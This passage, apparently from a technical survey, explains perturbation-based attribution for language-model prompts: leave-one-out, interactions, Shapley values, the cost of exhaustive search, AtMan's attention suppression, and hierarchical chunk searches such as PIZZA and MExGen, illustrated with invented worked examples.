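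Leave-one-out takes $n + 1$ calls if one call returns the log-probability of the whole reply. If the interface returns probabilities only for the next token, each token of the reply needs its own $n + 1$ calls. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying older explanation methods to language models, describes a case with 8 prompt tokens and 6 reply tokens, which gives 48 scores. Leave-one-out would take $6 \times 9 = 54$ calls to compute them. If the interface returns only text, each call has to be replaced by a batch of sampled answers. With 40 answers per prompt, testing a 50-word prompt takes $51 \times 40 = 2{,}040$ answers, about a third of what DBSA needs.

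### Two words that stand in for each other

*XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates what leave-one-out misses with the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If "doctor" is removed, "patient" still suggests a doctor, and the reverse also holds. The paper therefore predicts that leave-one-out will give both words low scores and rank "his" as the most important word. It reports no measurements for this example, so the log-probabilities below, all for one fixed reply, are invented.

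| Words kept | Log-probability of the reply |
|---|---|
| "doctor" and "patient" | −10 |
| "doctor" only | −11 |
| "patient" only | −11 |
| neither | −30 |

Leave-one-out gives each of the two words a score of $-10 - (-11) = 1$. Removing both produces a drop of 20, ten times the sum of their scores. If removing "his" produced a drop of 2, leave-one-out would rank "his" above each of them.

The interaction between two words measures this discrepancy. It is

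$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}) = -10 + 11 + 11 - 30 = -18.$$

Adding "doctor" to a prompt without "patient" raises the log-probability by 19, but adding it to a prompt with "patient" raises it by only 1. The interaction is the second gain minus the first, or -18. A negative interaction means that the words are redundant, with each adding less when the other is present, and a positive one means that each adds more.

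The size of an interaction depends on the rest of the prompt. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, therefore define it relative to a set $T$ of other words that stay in place:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

Suppose the prompt also mentioned a hospital, and removing both "doctor" and "patient" lowered the log-probability only to −15. With the other values unchanged, the interaction would be −3 instead of −18, because "hospital" would provide some of the same information.

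### Not measuring an interaction means assuming it is zero

Rearranging the definition gives the cost of removing two words from the full prompt:

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i,j\}) = \text{score}(i) + \text{score}(j) - \Delta_{ij}v(N \setminus \{i,j\}).$$

For the doctor and the patient, this is $1 + 1 + 18 = 20$. In *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris argue that anyone who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. A leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one word. People make the assumption when they add up scores to predict the effect of removing several words, or conclude from a low score that the model doesn't use the word.

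MacLeod and colleagues suggest checking for interactions by removing a set of parts together and comparing the change with the sum of the individual changes, which takes only one extra call. If the numbers differ, some of the parts interact, but the check doesn't show which ones. If they agree, there may be no interactions, or several may cancel out.

Testing every pair of words would not be enough either. MacLeod and colleagues describe a classifier that decides whether a sentence is in French. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English word has no effect, because the remaining words still show that the sentence is French. Replacing two words would probably have no effect either. The effect of each word and the interaction between each pair, measured by changing only one or two words of the full sentence, would then be close to zero, even though the classifier's answer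 depends entirely on the words.

Interactions also depend on the scale of $v$. Chang and colleagues write the leave-one-out score as a difference of probabilities, while Captum uses log-probabilities. In the invented example, the probability of the reply is $e^{-10} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ with both words, $1.7 \times 10^{-5}$ with one and practically zero with neither. Removing one word therefore lowers the probability by 63 percent, so each word gets a high score, and the interaction is positive, at about $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$. The words look complementary when $v$ is a probability, although they look redundant when it is a log-probability, so a claim that two words interact means little without the definition of $v$. Log-probabilities seem the better choice for this prompt, since they distinguish a reply that has become somewhat less likely from one that has become almost impossible.

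### The Shapley value

An interaction belongs to a pair of words, but people usually want one score per word. The Shapley value provides such a score, using a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. To apply it to a prompt, we remove all the words and add them back one at a time in a random order. A word's Shapley value is how much adding it raises $v$, averaged over all possible orders.

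With two words there are two orders. If "doctor" comes first, it raises the log-probability from −30 to −11, which is a gain of 19. If it comes second, it raises the log-probability from −11 to −10, a gain of 1. The average is 10. "Patient" also gets 10, and the two values add up to the 20 that removing both words costs. For $n$ words the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

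The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the words of $S$ come before word $i$.

The main argument for this rule is that no other rule has all four properties that Tsai and colleagues list. The scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Two words that always have the same effect get the same score. A word that never changes the output gets zero. If $v$ is the sum of two value functions, each word's score is the sum of its scores under those two functions.

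The last property helps in interpreting results for long replies. Miglani and colleagues sampled orders to estimate Shapley values for the biographical prompt about Dave, separately for the interests golfing, hiking and cooking. "Palm Coast" got 1.08, −0.88 and −0.27, and "lawyer" got 0.76, −0.20 and 0.03. The city is the most important part of the prompt for golfing. But its three values nearly cancel out, with a total of −0.07 compared with 0.59 for the occupation, so a single score for the whole reply would have hidden the city's influence.

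The Shapley value identifies "doctor" and "patient" as important, but it cannot show that they are redundant. The following table compares the original example with two others, also invented, in which removing both words lowers the model's output by the same amount.

| | Either word suffices | Separate effects | Both words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with both words | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| $v$ with one word | −11 | −20 | −30 |
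| $v$ with neither | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| Interaction | −18 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley value of each | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so someone who wants to change the reply by editing one word needs the leave-one-out scores, which show that a single edit has almost no effect in the first case and the full effect in the third. Having both scores is more informative than having either alone, because a gap between them shows that words interact.

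The Shapley value also relies on some very strange prompts. *Verified SHAP* (2026) gives the weight of a set of $k$ other words as $\frac{1}{n}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}$. There are $\binom{n-1}{k}$ such sets, so each size has a total weight of $1/n$. For a 30-word prompt, a tenth of the weight in a word's score therefore goes to adding it to fragments of at most two other words. The effect of adding "doctor" to "about his" is a poor guide to how a language model uses "doctor" in a complete request. Leave-one-out removes only one word from the real prompt, so it suffers less from the out-of-distribution problem.

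### Counting the combinations

To see why the exact calculation is so expensive, it helps to write $v$ as a sum of contributions from sets of words:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq S} a(R), \qquad a(R) = \sum_{T \subseteq R} (-1)^{|R|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

This is the Möbius transform. In the doctor example, the empty set contributes −30, each word alone contributes 19, and the pair contributes −18. These add up to −10, the value with both words. Any value function has exactly one such description, with one number for each subset, so there are four numbers for two words and $2^n$ for $n$ words. In general, none of these numbers can be calculated from the others.

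Twenty words have $2^{20}$ subsets, about a million. At one call per second, measuring them all takes 12 days. Thirty words take 34 years. A hundred words have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ subsets, too many for any computer to measure.

Limiting the search to small sets makes it much faster, but the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A hundred words have 4,950 pairs, which take less than an hour and a half to test at the same rate. They have 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five, and testing all the sets of five would take more than two years. If a prompt states the same request in five places, only a test that removes all five will show the request's full effect.

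Computing exact Shapley values for an ordinary network requires running it on all $2^n$ masked versions of the input, as *HarsanyiNet* (2023) points out. *HarsanyiNet* avoids this with a network designed to yield the exact values in a single run, but that doesn't help with a language model that already exists. In practice people estimate the values by sampling, which takes at least a couple of hundred calls according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

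### Interaction indices and the limit near 20 words

An interaction index extends the Shapley value by scoring sets of words as well as single words. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Shap scores every set of up to $\ell$ words. It chooses the scores so that, for every $S$, the scores of all the sets inside $S$ add up as closely as possible to $v(S)$, under a particular weighting.

With $\ell = 1$, Faith-Shap gives the ordinary Shapley values, 10 for each word in the doctor example. With $\ell = 2$, it gives 19 for each word and −18 for the pair, which add up to the total effect of 20. The older Shapley interaction index gives 10, 10 and −18, which add up to 2, and Tsai and colleagues object to it because it does not divide up the total effect. Once pairs get their own scores, the natural extensions of the four properties no longer determine a unique rule, so different indices can correctly calculate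 different scores for the same words.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing interaction indices scale only to about 20 inputs. An exact calculation for $n$ words needs $2^n$ model outputs, which is about a million for 20 words. Approximating the index takes fewer outputs, but the method still has to estimate one score for every set of up to $\ell$ words, and an ordinary regression needs at least as many outputs as there are scores. With $\ell = 3$, there are 1,351 scores for 20 words, counting the empty set, and 166,751 for 100 words. With $\ell = 5$, there are about 79 million for 100 words.

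The limit on input length therefore depends on what is being calculated. The exact calculation becomes infeasible near 20 words, and interactions among three or more words become infeasible on slightly longer inputs. Pairwise indices remain feasible beyond that, and Kang and colleagues compared their method with them on inputs of 32 to 63 units. To go further, a method has to assume that most of the scores are zero and find the others without listing every candidate.

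### Why some assumption is necessary

A cleverer choice of masks cannot remove the problem in general. Suppose that a prompt has $n$ words and that the model's output changes only when someone masks one particular set $K$ of $k$ words, no more and no fewer. Nobody knows which set it is, and any of the

$$M = \binom{n}{k}$$

sets of that size is possible.

Any procedure that tries masks one at a time, even one that uses earlier results to choose the next mask, will find no change until it tries $K$. A mask with a different number of words therefore rules out no candidates, and a mask with $k$ words rules out only itself. After $q$ unsuccessful calls, at least $M - q$ candidates remain, all equally consistent with the results. In the worst case, the procedure needs $M - 1$ calls to narrow the candidates to one, or $M$ calls if $K$ might not exist.

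Choosing combinations at random does not help much. If every candidate is equally likely to be $K$, the chance of trying $K$ within $q$ calls is at most $q/M$. For five words out of 100, a million calls have a 1.3 percent chance of finding it. The same limit applies to every method that learns about the model only through perturbed prompts, including sampled Shapley values.

Real language models are unlikely to behave like this, because masking one more word besides $K$ would have to restore the original output. Suppose instead that the output changes whenever all the words of $K$ are missing, whatever else is missing. We can then find $K$ quickly by masking every word, which changes the output, and restoring the words one at a time. If the output still differs from the original after we restore a word, that word is not in $K$ and we leave it restored. If the original output returns, the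 word is in $K$ and we mask it again. At the end, exactly the words of $K$ are masked. For 100 words this takes 102 calls, including one for the full prompt, whereas the search without the assumption may take 75 million.

This assumption, called monotonicity, is that masking more words never undoes a change. It holds reasonably well for the doctor and patient example, but not for "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentence Kang and colleagues quote from a film review. Masking "never" turns the praise into criticism, but masking "fails" as well removes the criticism. A procedure that relies on monotonicity can go wrong on such a sentence without any sign of the mistake in its results.

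### Published hardness results

The counting argument applies to someone who can only submit prompts. Even with access to the model's weights, an exact answer is probably hard to compute in general, according to results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require.

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that computing Shapley values is NP-hard or similarly intractable for several kinds of neural network, including recurrent ones, and for collections of decision trees such as random forests. Nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-hard problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and finding one would also solve a large class of other problems that quickly. The result covers the baseline variant, which replaces each missing feature with a fixed placeholder and is the variant closest to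 masking words in a prompt. *Verified SHAP* cites earlier work by Van den Broeck and colleagues that classifies computing Shapley values as #P-hard, a category that covers counting the solutions to a problem and that researchers consider harder than NP-hard.

Finding a small set of decisive words is also difficult. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) examines subset-minimal explanations, which are sets that stop being explanations if any member is removed. A greedy algorithm much like the procedure above finds such a set efficiently for explanations of a model's behaviour across all inputs, because the relevant value functions are monotone. For explanations of a single prediction, which include attribution for one prompt, the functions are not monotone, so the greedy algorithm fails, and the problem is hard for several kinds of explanation. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and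 Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) considers the related problem of finding the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's output. Counting the changes of a given size that do this is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist.

These are worst-case results. They rule out a fast algorithm that is exact for every network of a given kind, assuming, as most researchers do, that problems classed as hard have no fast solution. They do not show that a particular prompt is difficult, and they do not rule out approximations. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* uses networks simpler than transformers as its examples, but there is little reason to expect transformers to be easier.

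### How well single effects add up in practice

Leave-one-out would be enough if the effects of single words nearly always added up to their joint effect. In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the two match on 200 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They replaced random sets of prompt tokens, keeping the prompt the same length, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the effects of replacing each token alone.

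Wu and colleagues study how to choose training data, so they use gradients to calculate how useful each token of the solution would be for training the model towards a target task. They measure the effect of a prompt token as the change in this usefulness, rather than in log-probability, when another token replaces it. The effect has a separate value for each token of the solution.

The table compares the joint effects with the sums across the solution's tokens. The error is the sum of the absolute differences divided by the sum of the absolute values of both, so it runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two lists of effects are proportional, and rank correlation is 1 if both lists rank the tokens in the same order.

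| Prompt tokens replaced | Error | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 0.213 | 0.906 | 0.795 |
| 32 tokens | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.481 |
| 10% of the prompt | 0.392 | 0.741 | 0.645 |
| 50% of the prompt | 0.617 | 0.531 | 0.490 |
| 90% of the prompt | 0.711 | 0.458 | 0.432 |

An error of 0.213 would result if the joint effects were always about 1.5 times the sums, or the other way round. An error of 0.619 corresponds to a factor of more than 4. Even for large sets, the sums still help identify the tokens with the highest joint effects. With 90 percent of the prompt replaced, 55 percent of the solution's tokens in the top quarter by sum were also in the top quarter by joint effect, compared with 25 percent by chance. Wu and colleagues emphasize this agreement, which is what they need for selecting tokens. The errors are more worrying for attribution, because a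 sum that is wrong by a factor of 4 is a poor guide to what would happen if someone deleted the words.

The average error for pairs probably understates the error for pairs of redundant words, because redundant words tend to be related, while two tokens chosen at random from a mathematics problem usually have little to do with each other. In the doctor example, where the sum is 2 and the joint effect is 20, the same error measure gives $18/22 \approx 0.82$.

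Liu and colleagues found much better agreement for larger units of text. They removed whole paragraphs from HotpotQA prompts and compared the change in the reply's log-probability for each paragraph with the sum of the leave-one-out scores of that paragraph's sentences. The correlation for the 70-billion-parameter Llama was 0.97. Part of the difference may be because they measured log-probability rather than usefulness for training. Constant factors also don't affect a correlation, so it would be perfect even if every joint effect were twice the sum.

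The data make agreement easier, too. HotpotQA prompts contain many distracting paragraphs, for which both numbers should be close to zero. In a relevant paragraph, a single sentence may hold the needed fact, so removing the whole paragraph has little more effect than removing that sentence. The comparison also adds up scores only within paragraphs, although the questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. If two paragraphs stated the same fact, removing either paragraph, or any one sentence from them, could give a score near zero, and the two numbers would still agree.

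## Perturbing similar or adjacent words together

A method that cannot try every combination of words has to choose which ones to remove together. It can group words with similar meanings, assuming that one can replace another. It can also group neighbouring words and test them in a single model call, because most stretches of a long prompt contain nothing the reply depends on. Forming these groups takes no extra model calls.

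### Suppressing attention to a token

In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) introduce a method that groups tokens by similarity. AtMan, short for attention manipulation, leaves the text unchanged and reduces the model's attention to chosen tokens.

To suppress token $t$, AtMan multiplies the attention scores $s_{it}$ for its position by a constant before the softmax turns them into attention weights, and it does so in every head of every layer:

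$$\tilde{s}_{it} = (1-f)\, s_{it} \quad \text{for all } i.$$

Deiseroth and colleagues set $f = 0.9$, which leaves a tenth of each score. They then run the model and compute the target reply's cross-entropy $L_t$, its negative log-probability averaged over tokens. The attribution score is the increase over the unmodified model's cross-entropy $L$, $\phi_t = L_t - L$. The method is leave-one-out with suppression instead of deletion.

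The paper's example is the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and" with the target "fries". The unmodified model gives "fries" a cross-entropy of 1.72, or a probability of $e^{-1.72} \approx 0.18$. When each token is suppressed in turn, "burgers" produces the highest value, 14.2. If 14.2 is the new cross-entropy, the probability has fallen below one in a million and the attribution score is $14.2 - 1.72 \approx 12.5$. The paper calls 14.2 a "score", so it may already be the difference between the two cross-entropies, but "burgers" ranks highest either way.

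A negative $f$ amplifies a token. When a prompt mentioned both soccer and maths, Deiseroth and colleagues could push the continuation towards either subject. Scientific American reported that Aleph Alpha built AtMan into its language model in April 2023. *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, in Aleph Alpha's product documentation, explains how customers can suppress or amplify a token, a word or a sentence. Outsiders can't use the method on other companies' closed models, because it changes numbers inside every layer.

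Suppressing a token in only one layer worked less well than suppressing it in all layers. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the token's information still gets through the connections that carry each position's vector past the attention step.

They also argue that AtMan avoids the out-of-distribution problem because it leaves the value vectors unchanged, which seems too optimistic. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* found that merely hiding words from the attention step often produced out-of-distribution inputs for Gemma-it. AtMan suppresses words only partially, which is milder than hiding them, but the model never saw rescaled attention scores in training either.

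### Suppressing similar tokens at the same time

Suppressing one token at a time fails when the prompt contains the same information elsewhere. Deiseroth and colleagues encountered this problem mainly in images, which a model processes as a grid of patches with one token each. A panda covers many patches, and the model still recognizes it when one is suppressed.

AtMan therefore also suppresses the tokens that resemble the chosen one. It takes the vectors from the model's first embedding layer and computes the cosine similarity $c_{tj}$ between token $t$ and every token $j$. The rule for the scores becomes

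$$\tilde{s}_{ij} = \begin{cases} (1 - f\,c_{tj})\, s_{ij} & \text{if } c_{tj} \ge 0.7 \\ s_{ij} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The chosen token has similarity 1 with itself, so its scores shrink to 10 percent as before. Scores shrink to 28 percent for a token with similarity 0.8 and to 37 percent for one with similarity 0.7. A token with similarity 0.69 keeps its full scores, so a tiny difference in similarity can determine whether AtMan suppresses a word strongly or not at all.

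Computing the similarities takes a single matrix multiplication, which needs very little compute compared with running the model. AtMan changes which sets of tokens are tested, but the number of runs stays at $n$, plus one for the unmodified prompt, because every token still gets its own run with its own group of similar tokens. The page that hosts the code, Aleph Alpha's *AtMan*, describes the procedure as "exhaustive perturbation".

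Grouping also changes what a score means. In the invented example of the doctor and the patient, removing either word alone lowers the log-probability by 1, and removing both lowers it by 20. If a method always removed the two together, each would get a score of 20, and the scores would add up to twice the effect of removing both. The Shapley value gives each word 10. AtMan's scores are reasonable for finding the words that matter, but adding them up counts shared effects more than once.

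### Results on text and images

For text, Deiseroth and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Each question comes with a paragraph of about 153 tokens, in which annotators marked an answer that averages 3.4 tokens. A good attribution method should give the marked tokens high scores. For images, they had the model MAGMA complete the sentence "This is a picture of" for 27,871 pictures from the OpenImages dataset, in which annotators had outlined the object.

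They define precision as the share of the total attribution score that falls on marked tokens, and recall as the average score of the marked tokens relative to the highest score in the input. They do not report a useful baseline, which is to give every token the same score. The precision of this baseline equals the share of the input that the annotators marked, about 2 percent for SQuAD and 56 percent for OpenImages. Its recall is always 100 percent, so recall is not very informative unless precision is also high.

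| Method | Precision on SQuAD | Precision on OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' gradient method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| Input × gradient | 51.7 | 59.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 49.5 | 60.5 |
| GradCAM | – | 55.2 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Same score for every token (calculated) | 2 | 56 |

On text, AtMan scores only one point higher on precision than the gradient method designed for transformers, and slightly lower on recall. Its lead is larger on images, but every method there scores close to a baseline that gives all parts of the image equal scores, and GradCAM and attention rollout score below that baseline. With larger versions of MAGMA, AtMan's precision dropped slightly, to 64.8 at 13 billion parameters and 63.6 at 30 billion.

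The comparison includes no other perturbation method. Deiseroth and colleagues tried to apply LIME and SHAP but report that these took several hundred thousand runs, too many to be practical. Kou and colleagues used SHAP with 50 runs. The most informative addition would have been a comparison with deleting one token at a time, which takes as much computation as AtMan and works through a text interface.

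AtMan's clearest advantage over gradient methods is that it uses less memory. It uses about as much as an ordinary run of the model, while the method of Chefer and colleagues uses more than twice that. Even input × gradient, which stores very little, used over 50 percent more than an ordinary run. AtMan could handle a 34-billion-parameter model on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, which gradient methods could not.

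AtMan took between one and three seconds of computation to explain the 144 tokens of an image, about ten times as long as the gradient method, even with the runs batched and spread over four devices. The runs are independent, so an operator with idle machines can do them all at once. The abstract's description of "almost no extra cost" is fair only for memory.

### Whether the similarity step helps with text

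The evidence for suppressing similar tokens comes from images. Deiseroth and colleagues chose the factor 0.9 and the threshold 0.7 on a random sample of OpenImages pictures and kept both values for text. They also compared AtMan with and without the similarity step on OpenImages, where the step clearly helped. Without it, a single patch at the edge of the object often got the highest scores. For SQuAD, they report only the complete method, so its result there could be due entirely to suppressing single tokens.

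The step may help less on text. Deiseroth and colleagues justify cosine similarity by citing image encoders such as CLIP, whose training pulls the vectors of related inputs together. GPT-J's word embeddings were not trained this way, and Deiseroth and colleagues suggest in an appendix that similarities from BERT might work better for pure text. SQuAD is also a poor test of the step, because annotators mark one place in the paragraph as the answer. If the answer appears only once, the step has no redundancy to deal with.

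Suppressing similar tokens together should help with exact repetition. GPT-J's embedding layer gives every occurrence of a token the same vector, so repeated tokens have a similarity of 1 and AtMan suppresses them together. "Company" occurs four times in Rauba and colleagues' sample contract. DBSA changes one occurrence at a time, while AtMan would suppress all four at once. AtMan would also suppress every "the" at once, which is quite different from measuring the effect of one "the".

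Except when words are repeated exactly, similarity is an unreliable sign of redundancy, because words with similar embeddings often play different roles in a prompt. In the BERT model that Conti and colleagues studied, the second-closest token to "ashamed" was "proud". In the football report example, the model must identify the shortest of three field goals, which were 27, 21 and 25 yards. If the three numbers have similar embeddings, AtMan suppresses all three when it tests any one of them, and they get nearly the same score. The user can then see that the distances matter, but not that the answer came from 21.

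Redundant words can be dissimilar. A prompt that includes "keep it under 50 words" and, elsewhere, "be brief" makes the same request twice without any pair of similar words. "Doctor" and "patient" are related, but whether their similarity exceeds 0.7 depends on the embedding. If it doesn't, AtMan behaves like leave-one-out and finds almost no effect for either word. The similarity of two words' embeddings is the same in every prompt, but their redundancy depends on what the prompt requests and on the reply.

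### What happens to negative scores

AtMan's multiplication can also have the opposite of its intended effect. An attention score may be negative, and multiplying a negative score by 0.1 raises it towards zero. A score of zero has no special meaning, such as "no attention", because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them leaves the attention weights unchanged.

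The table shows two invented heads, each dividing its attention among three tokens. Before any change, both put 91 percent of it on the first token.

| | Score of the first token | Scores of the other two | Weight before | Weight after multiplying by 0.1 | Weight after adding log 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4 | 1 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Head B | −1 | −4 and −4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

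Each score in head B is 5 lower than in head A. Suppression works in head A, but in head B it raises the weight of the token it should suppress. Adding the logarithm of a factor, as in the last column, avoids this because it always reduces the token's weight relative to the others by that factor.

Deiseroth and colleagues discuss the additive version in an appendix and found it more natural in principle. On OpenImages, it slightly improved the results for single tokens but slightly worsened them when combined with the similarity step, so they kept the multiplication. They did not measure how often scores are negative in the heads that matter. Since the method applies one factor to hundreds of heads, a few that react the wrong way may distort the total only slightly, but a user cannot tell whether they have distorted it.

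### Testing a whole passage in one call

Unlike grouping similar words, grouping adjacent words reduces the number of model runs. Deiseroth and colleagues tried the simplest version on an employment contract of about 500 tokens. They split it at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", which gave about 50 chunks, and suppressed one chunk per run. When they asked the model for the hourly pay, the date and the country, the method highlighted the right passages with about 50 runs instead of 500. For the country, it highlighted the mention of Michigan, from which the model has to infer the United States. When they asked how many wheels a bicycle has, which the contract does not mention, no passage stood out. They tested only one document, as an illustration, so this is little evidence of how often chunking works.

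AtMan scores each chunk of the contract only as a whole, so it cannot show which word in a chunk matters. Hierarchical perturbation (HiPe), which *Believe The HiPe* (2021) introduced for images, starts with large chunks and splits only the promising ones. *PIZZA* (Rumbelow, 2024) presents an open-source library from the company Leap Laboratories that applies HiPe to prompts. The library needs only a model's outputs, so it works with closed models, but it splits the text with GPT-2's tokenizer when the model's own is not public.

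The procedure first divides the prompt into large, overlapping chunks. It removes or replaces one chunk at a time and scores the chunk by the change in the reply's probability or in the embedding of the reply's meaning. It then splits any chunk whose score exceeds a threshold and repeats the process on the smaller chunks until it reaches single tokens. The default threshold is halfway between the lowest and highest scores. Tokens in a chunk that is never split share that chunk's score.

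In one of PIZZA's examples, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and GPT-3.5 fails to work out what a newcomer would think is in it. "Apple" got the highest score, 0.36, and the three tokens of "pencils" got 0.09 each, which fits a model that ignored the label. Nine tokens in a row, from "enters" to "is", each got exactly 0.03, as one would expect if the search had discarded them as a single chunk.

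### How many calls a chunk search saves

Suppose a prompt has 1,024 tokens, the reply depends on only one of them, and, for simplicity, the chunks do not overlap. The search begins by testing 8 chunks of 128 tokens, with one call for each. One chunk shows an effect, so the search splits it into two halves of 64 tokens and tests both. Getting from 128 tokens to 1 takes seven rounds of halving, with two calls per round. The total is $8 + 7 \times 2 = 22$ calls, compared with 1,024 for testing each token separately. Both methods need one more call for the unchanged prompt.

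The saving depends on how many tokens matter and where they are. The next table assumes that the search splits exactly the chunks that contain an important token.

| Important tokens | Calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 8, one in each of the first chunks | 120 |
| 128, filling one of the first chunks | 262 |
| 128, evenly spaced | 1,016 |
| all 1,024 | 2,040 |
| *Leave-one-out, in every case* | *1,024* |

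PIZZA's developers say that if a reply relies on only 10 percent of the tokens, the search needs a fraction of the calls. This holds when those tokens are close together, as in a long document with one relevant passage. If an eighth of the tokens are important and they are evenly spaced, the search saves almost no calls, because every chunk of eight tokens contains an important one and the search has to split every chunk.

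In the worst case, the search is slower than testing every token. The developers estimate that it takes about $4n$ calls or more if the threshold is zero, the first chunk is the whole prompt and every token matters. Without overlaps, it would take about $2n$ calls, since each level has twice as many chunks as the one before. The developers consider such cases rare with a sensible threshold. They had no benchmark results for speed or accuracy and invited others to produce some.

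The mid-range threshold reduces computation by ignoring weaker effects. If perturbing one chunk lowers the log-probability of the reply by 10, perturbing another lowers it by 4, and perturbing the rest has no effect, the threshold is 5 and the search drops the second chunk. The search therefore finds only the strongest influences, and a chunk may have a low score only because another part of the prompt had a stronger effect.

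### Redundant words in different chunks

The search misses redundant words unless they share a chunk, even though joint perturbation is meant to handle redundancy. Suppose the 1,024-token prompt contains a request for French at token 200, in the second chunk, and another at token 800, in the seventh. Deleting any single chunk leaves at least one request in place, so the reply doesn't change and all eight chunks score zero. Since no score exceeds the threshold, the search stops at the first level after eight calls. It has found no important words, although deleting both requests would change the reply to English.

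Real scores would be small rather than exactly zero, and the highest always passes a mid-range threshold, so the search would continue. But if some other chunk contained a word with a modest effect of its own, the search would follow that word and drop both requests. *Believe The HiPe* acknowledges that, for images, the method cannot detect two separate features whose joint effect is greater than the sum of their individual effects.

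The search does better if the two requests are at tokens 10 and 20. Deleting tokens 1 to 128 removes both requests and has the full effect, as does deleting tokens 1 to 64 or tokens 1 to 32. The next split separates the requests, so both halves score zero and the search ends after 14 calls, with tokens 1 to 32 marked as important. Leave-one-out would not have found this passage in 1,024 calls. The search would miss requests at tokens 128 and 129, even though they are closer together, because they fall into different chunks. Overlapping chunks make the result depend less on where the boundaries lie, but they require more calls.

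Searching by chunks can also miss words that leave-one-out would find. In "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "fails" as well undoes the effect of masking "never". The two words are adjacent, so nearly every chunk contains both or neither. If the rest of a favourable review determines the prediction after the chunk is deleted, the chunk gets a low score and the search discards it without testing "never" alone. The search assumes that deleting a chunk will reveal the effect of any word in it, which may not happen when words in the chunk have opposing effects.

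One extra call can show that a search has missed something. Applied here, MacLeod and colleagues' check is to delete all eight chunks at once and compare the effect with the sum of their eight scores. In the example with two distant requests, the sum is zero but the joint effect is large. However, an input with nearly the whole prompt deleted is very far out of distribution.

### MExGen: from sentences to phrases and words

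Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, use a similar descent but split the text along linguistic boundaries. Their method, MExGen, is meant for tasks such as summarizing an article or answering a question about it. A parser (a program that analyses grammar) divides the text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases of at most about ten words, and words. This avoids chunks that begin mid-phrase and gives readers units they can understand.

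MExGen scores the larger units first, for example the sentences. It rescales the scores $\phi_s$ so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest 1,

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\phi_s - \min \phi}{\max \phi - \min \phi} - 1,$$

and splits a sentence only if it is among the $k$ highest and $\psi_s$ reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0 would be the same as PIZZA's mid-range. For a small summarization model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences and used a threshold of about 1/3, which means two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For larger models they split the top quarter of the sentences without any threshold.

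MExGen keeps each sentence it doesn't split as one unit, so its second round scores a mixture of whole sentences and phrases. HiPe, by contrast, discards some chunks entirely. Keeping whole sentences gives redundant ones another chance to score highly if the scoring method deletes several units at once, though their first scores will often have been too low for MExGen to split them.

Users can choose between three scoring methods. The simplest is leave-one-out. C-LIME deletes random sets of at most two or three units and fits a linear model to the results. L-SHAP, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted from earlier work, approximates the Shapley value by deleting only neighbouring units together. If $B_i$ contains the units within distance $M$ of unit $i$, its score is

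$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{\substack{A \subseteq B_i \\ |A| \le K}} \binom{|B_i|}{|A|}^{-1} \bigl( v(N \setminus A) - v(N \setminus (A \cup \{i\})) \bigr).$$

The formula measures the added effect of deleting unit $i$ when up to $K$ of its neighbours are already missing, and averages the results, giving equal weight to each number of missing neighbours. For the larger models, $M$ was 1 and $K$ was 2, so each unit had two neighbours. This takes about four calls per unit, because neighbouring units share most of the deletions they need.

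Applied to the doctor and the patient, the formula shows what the restriction to neighbours costs. Suppose the two are adjacent units and the neighbour on the doctor's other side has no effect. With "patient" present, deleting "doctor" costs 1, and with "patient" missing it costs 19. The score is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(1) + \tfrac{1}{6}(19) + \tfrac{1}{3}(19) = 10,$$

the same as the Shapley value. If "patient" is more than one unit away, the method never deletes the two together, and the score of "doctor" falls to 1, the same as under leave-one-out.

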